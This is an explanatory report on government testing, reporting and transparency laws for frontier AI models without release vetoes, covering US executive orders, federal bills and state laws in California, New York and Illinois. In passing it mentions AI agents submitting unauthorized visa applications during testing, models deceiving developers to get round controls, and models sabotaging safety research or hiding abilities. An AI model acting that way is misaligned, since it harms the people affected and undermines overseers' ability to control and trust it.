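# Mandatory government testing of AI models without power to block their release

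## What testing access without a veto means

Mandatory government testing without a release veto is regulation that requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to let a public body examine those models or to hand over the results of their own tests. The developer still decides whether to release the model. Lawmakers define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, the developer's revenue or what the model can do in tests. The public bodies that test models include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office.

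Government testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for unwanted behaviour. They also test the safeguards meant to keep a model from doing harm: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who may use it. A finding is anything a test shows about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards.

When testing carries no veto, a developer can legally release a model even after a government tester finds a serious problem with it. The test would then achieve very little on the view of Hatheway (2026), who argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. She was responding to a reported White House plan to examine new models without necessarily blocking any. The executive order that followed in June 2026 made the examination voluntary,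 and its stated reason for restraint was that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a consequence, because a finding can have consequences other than a block.

### The ladder of powers

From weakest to strongest, the powers a government can have over a model's release are voluntary access, compelled information, compelled access, a waiting period before release, orders to fix problems, withdrawal after release, and a veto.

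Developers in the United States currently give the government testing access voluntarily. They sign agreements with CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, by the time it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a framework for voluntary access of up to 30 days before a model goes to outside partners.

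Compelled information means the developer must answer questions and hand over documents. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to require this. Officials who have only documents depend on the tests the developer thought to run.

Compelled access removes that dependence. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) each frontier model at least 21 days before its release. The agency would receive the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the software needed to run it. The EU already has a power of this kind under the European Commission's *Article 92*, with fines for refusal.

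Under a waiting period, the developer cannot release the model until a set time has passed. The best-known American example is in merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, normally for 30 days according to the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, though the Federal Trade Commission can end the wait early. If officials still object when the period ends, they must ask a federal court to stop the deal because they cannot forbid it themselves, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a similar design. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a judge that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, according to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

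Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also takes back or disables what users already have, which is hard to imagine for a model whose weights anyone could download.

Under a release veto, a product stays off the market until an authority is satisfied. This arrangement is more commonly called licensing, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls it approval regulation and uses the American regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear power as models for AI regulation.

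Testing access without a veto includes the powers to compel information, compel access and impose a waiting period. Voluntary access falls short of this because a developer can decline. Powers to order a fix or a withdrawal go further, but they still leave the release decision to the developer if the authority uses them only after release. An order to fix a model before release, backed by a ban, would in effect be a veto.

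Real laws and bills rarely fit on one rung. Warner's bill mandates access and leaves the NSA's advice to the developer voluntary, but a developer that skipped the testing duty would pay at least $100,000 for every day its model was available without that advice. To cure the violation, it would have to take the model off the market and then give the NSA access. Another U.S. Senate bill would bar deployment by any developer that had not complied with its testing duties, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Both bills would let the government punish a developer for withholding a model from testing, rather than for releasing one that did badly in the test. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, comes close to the latter. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*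 (2026), though a developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

Some writers see the ladder as a series of stages that follow one another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a sequence in which companies first share their own test results, independent bodies then run tests with access to the model, and regulators finally decide whether to authorise release. This is a proposal rather than a forecast, and an access-only mandate could just as well remain in place without regulators ever gaining the power to block release.

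### One finding, from test to release

Warner's bill is specific enough to follow a finding through it. Three weeks before launch the developer delivers the model to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. Because the bill covers any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance, the testers have reason to alter the model as well as question it, and for that they need the weights. Say that they strip out the refusal training and discover that the model can break into the control software of water utilities. (The example is invented.)

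The finding now goes to the developer, as guidance from the NSA's director on how to reduce the threat. It may also reach utilities, since the bill would open a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure can test how unreleased models affect their own systems. The bill's testing provisions do not require anyone to publish the results, and they allow limits on what researchers may publish when classified or proprietary information is involved.

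The developer can then repair the model, release it to a small group of users, postpone the launch, or launch on the planned day with the problem in place. The bill does not prohibit the last option. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), pointed to further gaps: release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and the bill has no rule for tests that overrun the 21 days and no procedure for a developer that disputes the result. The firm also thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

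### Five routes by which a finding can matter

If the developer is free to ignore the finding, its effect has to come by one of five routes.

1. The developer repairs the flaw. This is what CAISI's agreements are for, among other things: NIST lists voluntary product improvements as one of their aims. The route needs no publicity and no legal threat, only a developer that learns something and cares about it.

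2. The public reacts. Customers may go elsewhere, investors may worry and journalists may ask why the company released a model that it had been warned about. For any of that to happen people outside government must hear of the finding, which is why Hatheway wants independent institutes that publish both their methods and their results.

3. Courts award damages. A warning that arrived before release can help an injured person to show that the developer knew of the danger. Its value depends on whether the claimant can obtain it, and on whether the law in question makes the developer liable at all.

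4. Officials use other powers. A government that cannot block a release under its testing law may have some other statute to hand. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, which forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The mere prospect of compulsion may also make a developer more cooperative, an effect that political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy.

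5. Officials prepare defences. The June order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse that would find software vulnerabilities, check them and coordinate the distribution of patches. A finding about a model's hacking ability tells such a body where to look first.

Each route depends on a different audience seeing the findings. A confidential report to the developer and the NSA can lead to repairs and better defences, but customers cannot react to a report they have not seen, and it may never come before a court. Publishing everything would make the findings available to customers and courts, but could also give attackers a description of what the model can do. So an access mandate's effect depends a good deal on the rules about who may see the findings.

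Unlike the other options, preparing defences does not depend on the developer. Water utilities can still patch their systems if the company ignores the warning. But preparation takes time. Three weeks may be enough to fix a known security flaw in a widely used program, though it is plainly not enough to build new defences against a disease.

### A simple model of the developer's decision

A small calculation helps to show when a finding should change what a developer does. Let *p* be the probability, as the developer sees it, that releasing the model unrepaired will lead to serious harm. Let *L* be the loss that the developer itself would then bear, through damages, fines, lost customers and the like. Let *C* be the cost of delaying the release to make the repair. A developer that looks only to its own money delays and repairs when

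*p* × *L* > *C*

and releases otherwise. All the figures that follow are invented. Delay costs $50 million throughout.

| Risk the developer believes in | Its own loss if harm occurs | Expected loss | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | Releases |
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | Delays and repairs |
| 10% | $300 million | $30 million | Releases |

A developer that believes the risk is 2% will release its model. If a government test leads it to raise that estimate to 10%, the expected loss from release becomes twice the cost of delay, and the developer repairs the model. In this case, testing access changes the developer's decision without a veto. But if the developer's own staff had already put the risk at 10%, it would have repaired the model anyway, and the test would change only what officials know.

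In the last row, the developer fully believes the finding but releases the model anyway, because too little of the harm would fall on it. The developer repairs the model only when the risk exceeds *C* divided by *L*, which is 5% if it stands to lose $1 billion and about 17% if it stands to lose $300 million. More testing would change this developer's decision only if it revealed a much greater danger. At a 10% risk, the developer would also decide to repair if its own loss rose above $500 million, and the second, third and fourth routes can all raise it that far. A developer that expects lawsuits, bad publicity or an order to withdraw the model will count them in *L* before they happen.

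The argument for a veto is that the formula leaves out harm to the public. Suppose that misuse of the model would cost the public $20 billion. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is $400 million, eight times the $50 million cost of waiting, but a developer with only $1 billion of its own at stake would still release the model. An authority with a veto could weigh the whole $20 billion. The argument against a veto is that the authority pays none of the $50 million but takes the blame if something goes wrong, so it may well hold back models that would have done no harm. Testing access without a veto avoids this, but it lets developers release some models whose expected harm to the public exceeds the cost of waiting.

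It is uncertain how often government testers will find something a developer does not already know. Hatheway notes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, which suggests that developers will know their models better than any official on most subjects. National security is the most likely exception. Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about what attackers want and what they still lack. MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the House bill, told an audience in November that outside testing organisations cannot replace government testers because they lack the necessary security clearances.

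The calculation is crude in other ways. Few repairs remove a risk entirely, so the developer should weigh the cost of delay against only the part of the risk that the repair removes. If it has $1 billion at stake, a repair that cuts the risk from 10% to 6% saves it $40 million in expected loss, which is less than the delay costs. A test that misses a danger may also lead a developer to lower its estimate of the risk from 10% to 2% and release a model it would otherwise have repaired. If developers have to observe a waiting period before release, a repair they can finish in that time costs them much less. And some developers will hold back a dangerous model at a loss, because the people who run them do not want to cause a disaster.

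Even so, the calculation is useful for judging the cases. Access alone can change a developer's conduct if the developer learns something new from the test or stands to lose more by ignoring the finding. If neither happens, the developer will do what it would have done without the test, and any benefit will have to come from what officials do with the finding.

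## The 2023 US order to report test results

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it remained in force for less than fifteen months. One section required developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government what they were training, how they were protecting it and what their own safety tests had found. The order did not give officials access to the models or any say over their release. It is the clearest example of a government using compulsion only to obtain information.

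### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duty within 90 days on any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model with these abilities counted even if it refused every dangerous request.

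Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department set its own. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. Real training takes longer, but a list of such clusters would help officials identify who could train a reportable model.

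Developers had to supply three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over results only if they had run tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, or a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

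Section 4.2 gave the government no power to delay or forbid a release, whatever the reports revealed.

### From survey to revocation

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies that it believed were developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that "companies need to meet that bar". The reporting duty itself set no safety standard, so a company could comply in full by reporting that its model had failed every test.

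In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making this one-off survey a regular requirement. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that their combined paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau also acknowledged that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would mostly have applied to future models.

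The draft gave officials a generous six months' notice of a large training run, but it did not tie any report to the model's launch date. Officials might therefore have learned what the model could do only after its release. For example, a company could answer the bureau's questions in May, finish its safety tests in mid-June and launch the model on 1 July, two weeks before its next notification was due on 15 July. Unless officials happened to ask again in June, the public would have the model before the government had the test results.

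Very little is publicly known about the reports that companies submitted. In the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), officials stated that companies had notified them of their red-team results, training plans and computing clusters. The officials named no company or model and described no danger that the reports had revealed. It is unclear which models the test results covered, since so few could have crossed the threshold.

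President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just under a year after the survey. It was one of 78 entries listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and none was specific to AI. The revocation also removed the instruction that the draft rule was meant to carry out.

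### The case for knowing early

The argument for such a duty is that governments handle AI badly when it takes them by surprise. People in the field call the remedy government situational awareness, meaning that officials have up-to-date knowledge of what AI systems can do and what is coming. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, two years before the order. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learn about AI mostly by convening experts occasionally, which is too slow. They predicted that without steady measurement, companies would know increasingly more than governments about AI, and releases would catch policymakers off guard and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

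They also thought that officials could anticipate many developments in AI. The more computation a developer uses to train a language model, the greater the model's potential for benefit and harm, so a government that tracks large uses of computation can tell who is about to build a powerful model. It can then act early and more gently than if it had to regulate in a hurry. If research on AI for cyberattacks suddenly grows, for example, the government can put more money into cyberdefence.

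Whittlestone and Clark, however, wanted governments to study published research and products on sale. They proposed no reporting duty and said explicitly that they did not want officials to have privileged access to companies' information. Requiring companies to report is justified only if public sources reveal some dangers too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they do, because without government visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for the protection of whistleblowers. Some information never shows in a finished product, such as how far a company uses AI to build its next model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies disclose this, according to *Policy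 proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The Trump administration, which revoked Biden's order, has since accepted part of this reasoning. Its June 2026 order is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reads it as an attempt to show the government new capabilities early while strengthening the systems that attackers are most likely to target. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's task force on AI, said he wanted talks with developers in which "the government is informed, but we're also not holding people back". His task force is considering mandatory reporting, at least of incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

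### Decisions that could depend on a report

A report is valuable only if it might change what an official does. Suppose, with invented figures, that patching a set of government computers costs $20 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if a coming model can break into them. Officials who put the chance of that at 5% expect patching to prevent only $10 million of damage, so they don't patch. An accurate report would change their minds in the 5% of cases where the danger is real, for a net saving of $180 million each time, so on average it is worth $9 million. Officials who put the chance at 95% will patch anyway, so the report is worth only $1 million to them, because there is a 5% chance that it would spare them the $20 million expense. A report that arrives after the attack has no value for this decision.

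Officials could have used the reports that the order required to make several decisions. Results on a model's ability to find software flaws could help an agency decide which of its systems to patch first, or whether to replace an old one sooner. Evidence that a model gave real help with biological weapons might lead health officials to brief hospitals and emergency services and to buy diagnostic tests. If a company's description of how it guarded its model weights suggested weak security, counterintelligence officers could warn the company. Lawmakers could use the reports to judge whether a bill was necessary, and the Commerce Department needed them to keep the reporting threshold up to date, as the order required.

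But most of these decisions belong to people outside the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) and the draft rule listed uses for the data that were largely about national defence, such as deciding which models were secure enough for military products and whether to invest in countering a dangerous capability. The draft rule had no procedure for getting a finding about a pathogen to a hospital. Whittlestone and Clark had warned about this sort of failure, in which a government pays for a measuring body that is not connected to the officials who make the decisions. They recommended starting with small projects, each for a named group of officials with a known need.

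During testing between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said that officials immediately told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The officials were ready to act and did not need a veto, although prompt reporting might have led them to give that instruction sooner.

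### Objections to relying on reports

Officials may not understand the results they receive. If a company writes that its model gave "limited help" with a task in virology, officials need to know how hard the task was, how hard the testers tried and how much a person could have done with a search engine. *The Closing Window*, which favours mandatory reporting, acknowledges that researchers have only begun to work out how AI might cause a disaster and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the threshold, which uses computing power to decide who must report. Computing power measures what goes into a model, and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one.

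Supporters can reply that officials who read reports from the same companies every quarter, and can ask follow-up questions, will learn to recognise evasive answers. Whittlestone and Clark expected knowledgeable staff to be among the main benefits of monitoring. This is a good argument for the quarterly rule but a weaker one for a single survey, which gave officials very little practice.

More seriously, the order left officials dependent on the developers' own tests. A company that looked less hard for dangers would have fewer to report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Officials who read a summary of a test they cannot repeat are relying largely on faith. The best reply is that a thin report is itself informative. If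 four companies describe thorough tests on biological weapons and a fifth describes none, officials know which company to question. They could also compare a company's report with what government testers found, but only if the developer had volunteered its models. Without access to the other developers' models, officials could ask questions but had no independent way to check the answers.

The third objection is that the reports were secret. The bureau promised to treat everything it received as confidential, and the statute forbids disclosure unless the President decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. As a result, the reports could not prompt a public reaction and probably could not lead to court action. Whittlestone and Clark had imagined governments publishing rankings of AI systems, so that companies would compete to do well and hesitate to release a harmful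 product, but confidential reports cannot create that pressure.

Secrecy keeps details from attackers and may make companies more candid, since competitors cannot read their answers. These reasons do not explain why the government published so little summary information. It could have announced, without exposing anybody's secrets, how many companies had reported, how many had tested for each of the four dangers and how often officials had acted on a result.

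### Whether the order changed what developers did

The order's design suggests that it had little effect on developers. A company learned nothing about its own model by reporting to the government, so its estimate of the risk stayed the same. Because the reports were confidential, they also did little to increase the losses a company could expect from releasing a dangerous model. The order might still have influenced some decisions. A company that had to answer a question about whether its model could copy itself might have tested for this for the first time, and executives might have hesitated to launch a model after telling the government in writing that it had failed a test.

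The public record does not show whether the order changed how companies tested their models or led any of them to repair or postpone one. Companies evidently filed reports, which shows that a duty of this kind is workable, but nobody outside government can compare their testing before and after January 2024. Even the full reports might not show the order's effect, because by October 2024 two leading developers had also agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Those agreements could also explain a change in the two developers' conduct.

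After the order was revoked in January 2025, the developers that worked with government testers did not become less forthcoming. CAISI, the institute's successor, has kept testing models under voluntary agreements. This suggests that the order was not the main reason these developers shared their safety work with the government. It is only weak evidence that the order was unnecessary, because developers that volunteer for testing are the least likely to need a legal duty to report.

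## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

California introduced its own reporting duty about eight months after President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its text. Unlike Biden's order, these laws make developers publish much of their safety information and penalise large developers that break their own published safety plans.

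### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

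A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer uses to recognise a dangerous model, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The plan is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

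The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why.

Other information goes only to officials, according to the full text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as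 the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department in 2026 would probably not qualify, unless the agents had deceived the company in that way.

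New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds for computation and revenue, the same ten subjects and nearly the same definitions. The final New York act is slightly more demanding about the plan, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject (New York State Senate, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit.

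| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
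| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

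New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or releasing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. No clause lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not licensing, though it resembles it. The penalty for not filing is small for a company with revenue above $500 million: $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the running costs.

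### No access for state testers

None of the three laws gives a state official access to a model. Developers must hand over plans, summaries and incident reports, but they need not provide an interface, a version with reduced safeguards or the weights. California's law requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, and a developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's new office may consider further "reporting or publication requirements", but that power does not obviously extend to running tests.

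Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to requiring access to models. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It might argue that it also has to run the model to check a reported result. But the auditor is a private body that the developer chooses and pays, and it judges whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. State officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

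The three laws therefore give officials no power to repeat a test when they doubt the published result. The best substitute may be an account from the developer's staff, since an employee who ran a test can explain what a two-line summary of it leaves out. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. New York's final act has no such protection of its own.

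### The release ban that New York dropped

The New York legislature originally passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through certain weapons or through serious crimes that a model committed on its own. The ban also applied to a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

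Developers would not have needed anyone's approval before a launch under the bill. The Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce it, and could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction ordering a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. The bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

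Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original article with one that omits the ban, the power to seek injunctions and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

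Both chambers of New York's legislature had passed a bill banning dangerous releases, but the final act replaced the ban with disclosure. In the quoted passage of her memorandum, Hochul objects that the ban was vague and does not claim that disclosure would make the public safer. Her objection has some merit, because a developer may not know whether a court would call a 2% risk unreasonable, but the legislature could have addressed it by defining the risk more precisely. The final act merely states in its findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

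California's lawmakers also weakened their bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, according to a California Legislature analysis.

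### How a published plan becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its plan or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. This lets legislators make a company's promises legally binding without having to decide what the company should promise.

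Suppose a developer's plan prohibits releasing any model that can break into industrial control systems unless its filters stop at least 99% of harmful requests. The developer then releases a model that can break into them, with filters that stop only 90%. It has broken its plan and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, even if its transparency report gives the true figure. If it reports 99%, it has also made a false statement, a second violation that could bring another penalty of up to $1 million.

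The company can spend less by changing the plan on 28 February to require filters that stop 90%. It then has until 30 March to publish the change and a justification. It could argue that it complied with the plan in force on launch day, even though the old plan would still have been the public one. The Attorney General might answer that leaving the old plan online was misleading. But once the company has published the change, it can keep selling the model under the weaker plan.

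Even for the clearest breach, SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a civil penalty. In the first section's calculation, a developer compared a delay costing $50 million with an expected loss of $20 million from release. A $1 million penalty, even if certain, raises the cost of release to $21 million, so the developer still releases. The $10 million maximum in New York's original bill would have raised it to only $30 million. An injunction would have changed the decision much more, because a developer that expects a court to halt its model gains little by launching early.

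The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a rich developer. If the penalty has any effect, it is probably because a public finding that the company broke a safety promise could cost it far more than the fine in lost customers and lawsuits.

### The record since January 2026

Most of what developers have filed under SB 53 is confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, outsiders can examine published plans and transparency reports but have no official count of incidents.

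The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own plan, the Preparedness Framework, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The plan requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the model had reached the high-risk level, but the group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

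OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the plan, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, according to Fortune.

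The dispute shows a weakness in holding a company to a plan it wrote itself. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court of what OpenAI's plan meant, and OpenAI would argue for the most lenient reading. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, but it covers only statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the plan.

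The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet paid a penalty under SB 53.

The change in this case was to OpenAI's safety report, which explained how the company read the plan. OpenAI released the model without the safeguards that the Midas Project believed were required, and there is no public sign that the complaint altered the model or its availability. But SB 53 turned the group's criticism into an allegation of lawbreaking, which OpenAI had more reason to answer.

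It is harder to tell how much SB 53 changed published plans in general. The legislature found that the major developers already published them voluntarily, so a plan published in 2026 is poor evidence that the law worked. Better evidence would be a developer that added a stricter threshold, repaired a model to meet one, or postponed a launch because the model could not meet one. The public record does not link any repair or postponement to SB 53.

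### Independent auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois's audit deals with part of this problem. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety plans, reports and public statements. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that California and New York law impose no equivalent duty.

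Under this law, the hypothetical developer with the 90% filters would take a much greater risk by claiming 99%, because an auditor could compare the claim with the company's own test records. If the company had instead weakened its plan to require only 90%, the auditor would have less to report. Because the audit measures a developer against its own promises, it is much better at catching lies than at catching plans that require too little. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

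California took a softer approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria and procedures for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses, and must have procedures for suspending or removing designated organizations that misbehave. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

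Neither form of recognition gives an assessor a right to examine any model. The law does not require a developer to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer might volunteer because customers prefer audited products, or because the law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from its system. SB 813 may matter more in Illinois, where developers will need competent auditors from the day California's criteria are due.

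### Weak plans and the prospect of stricter rules

Critics object that developers decide how much to promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53's minimum requirement was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law may even give developers that fear enforcement a reason to be vague, because a promise to withhold any model scoring above 40% on a particular test is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

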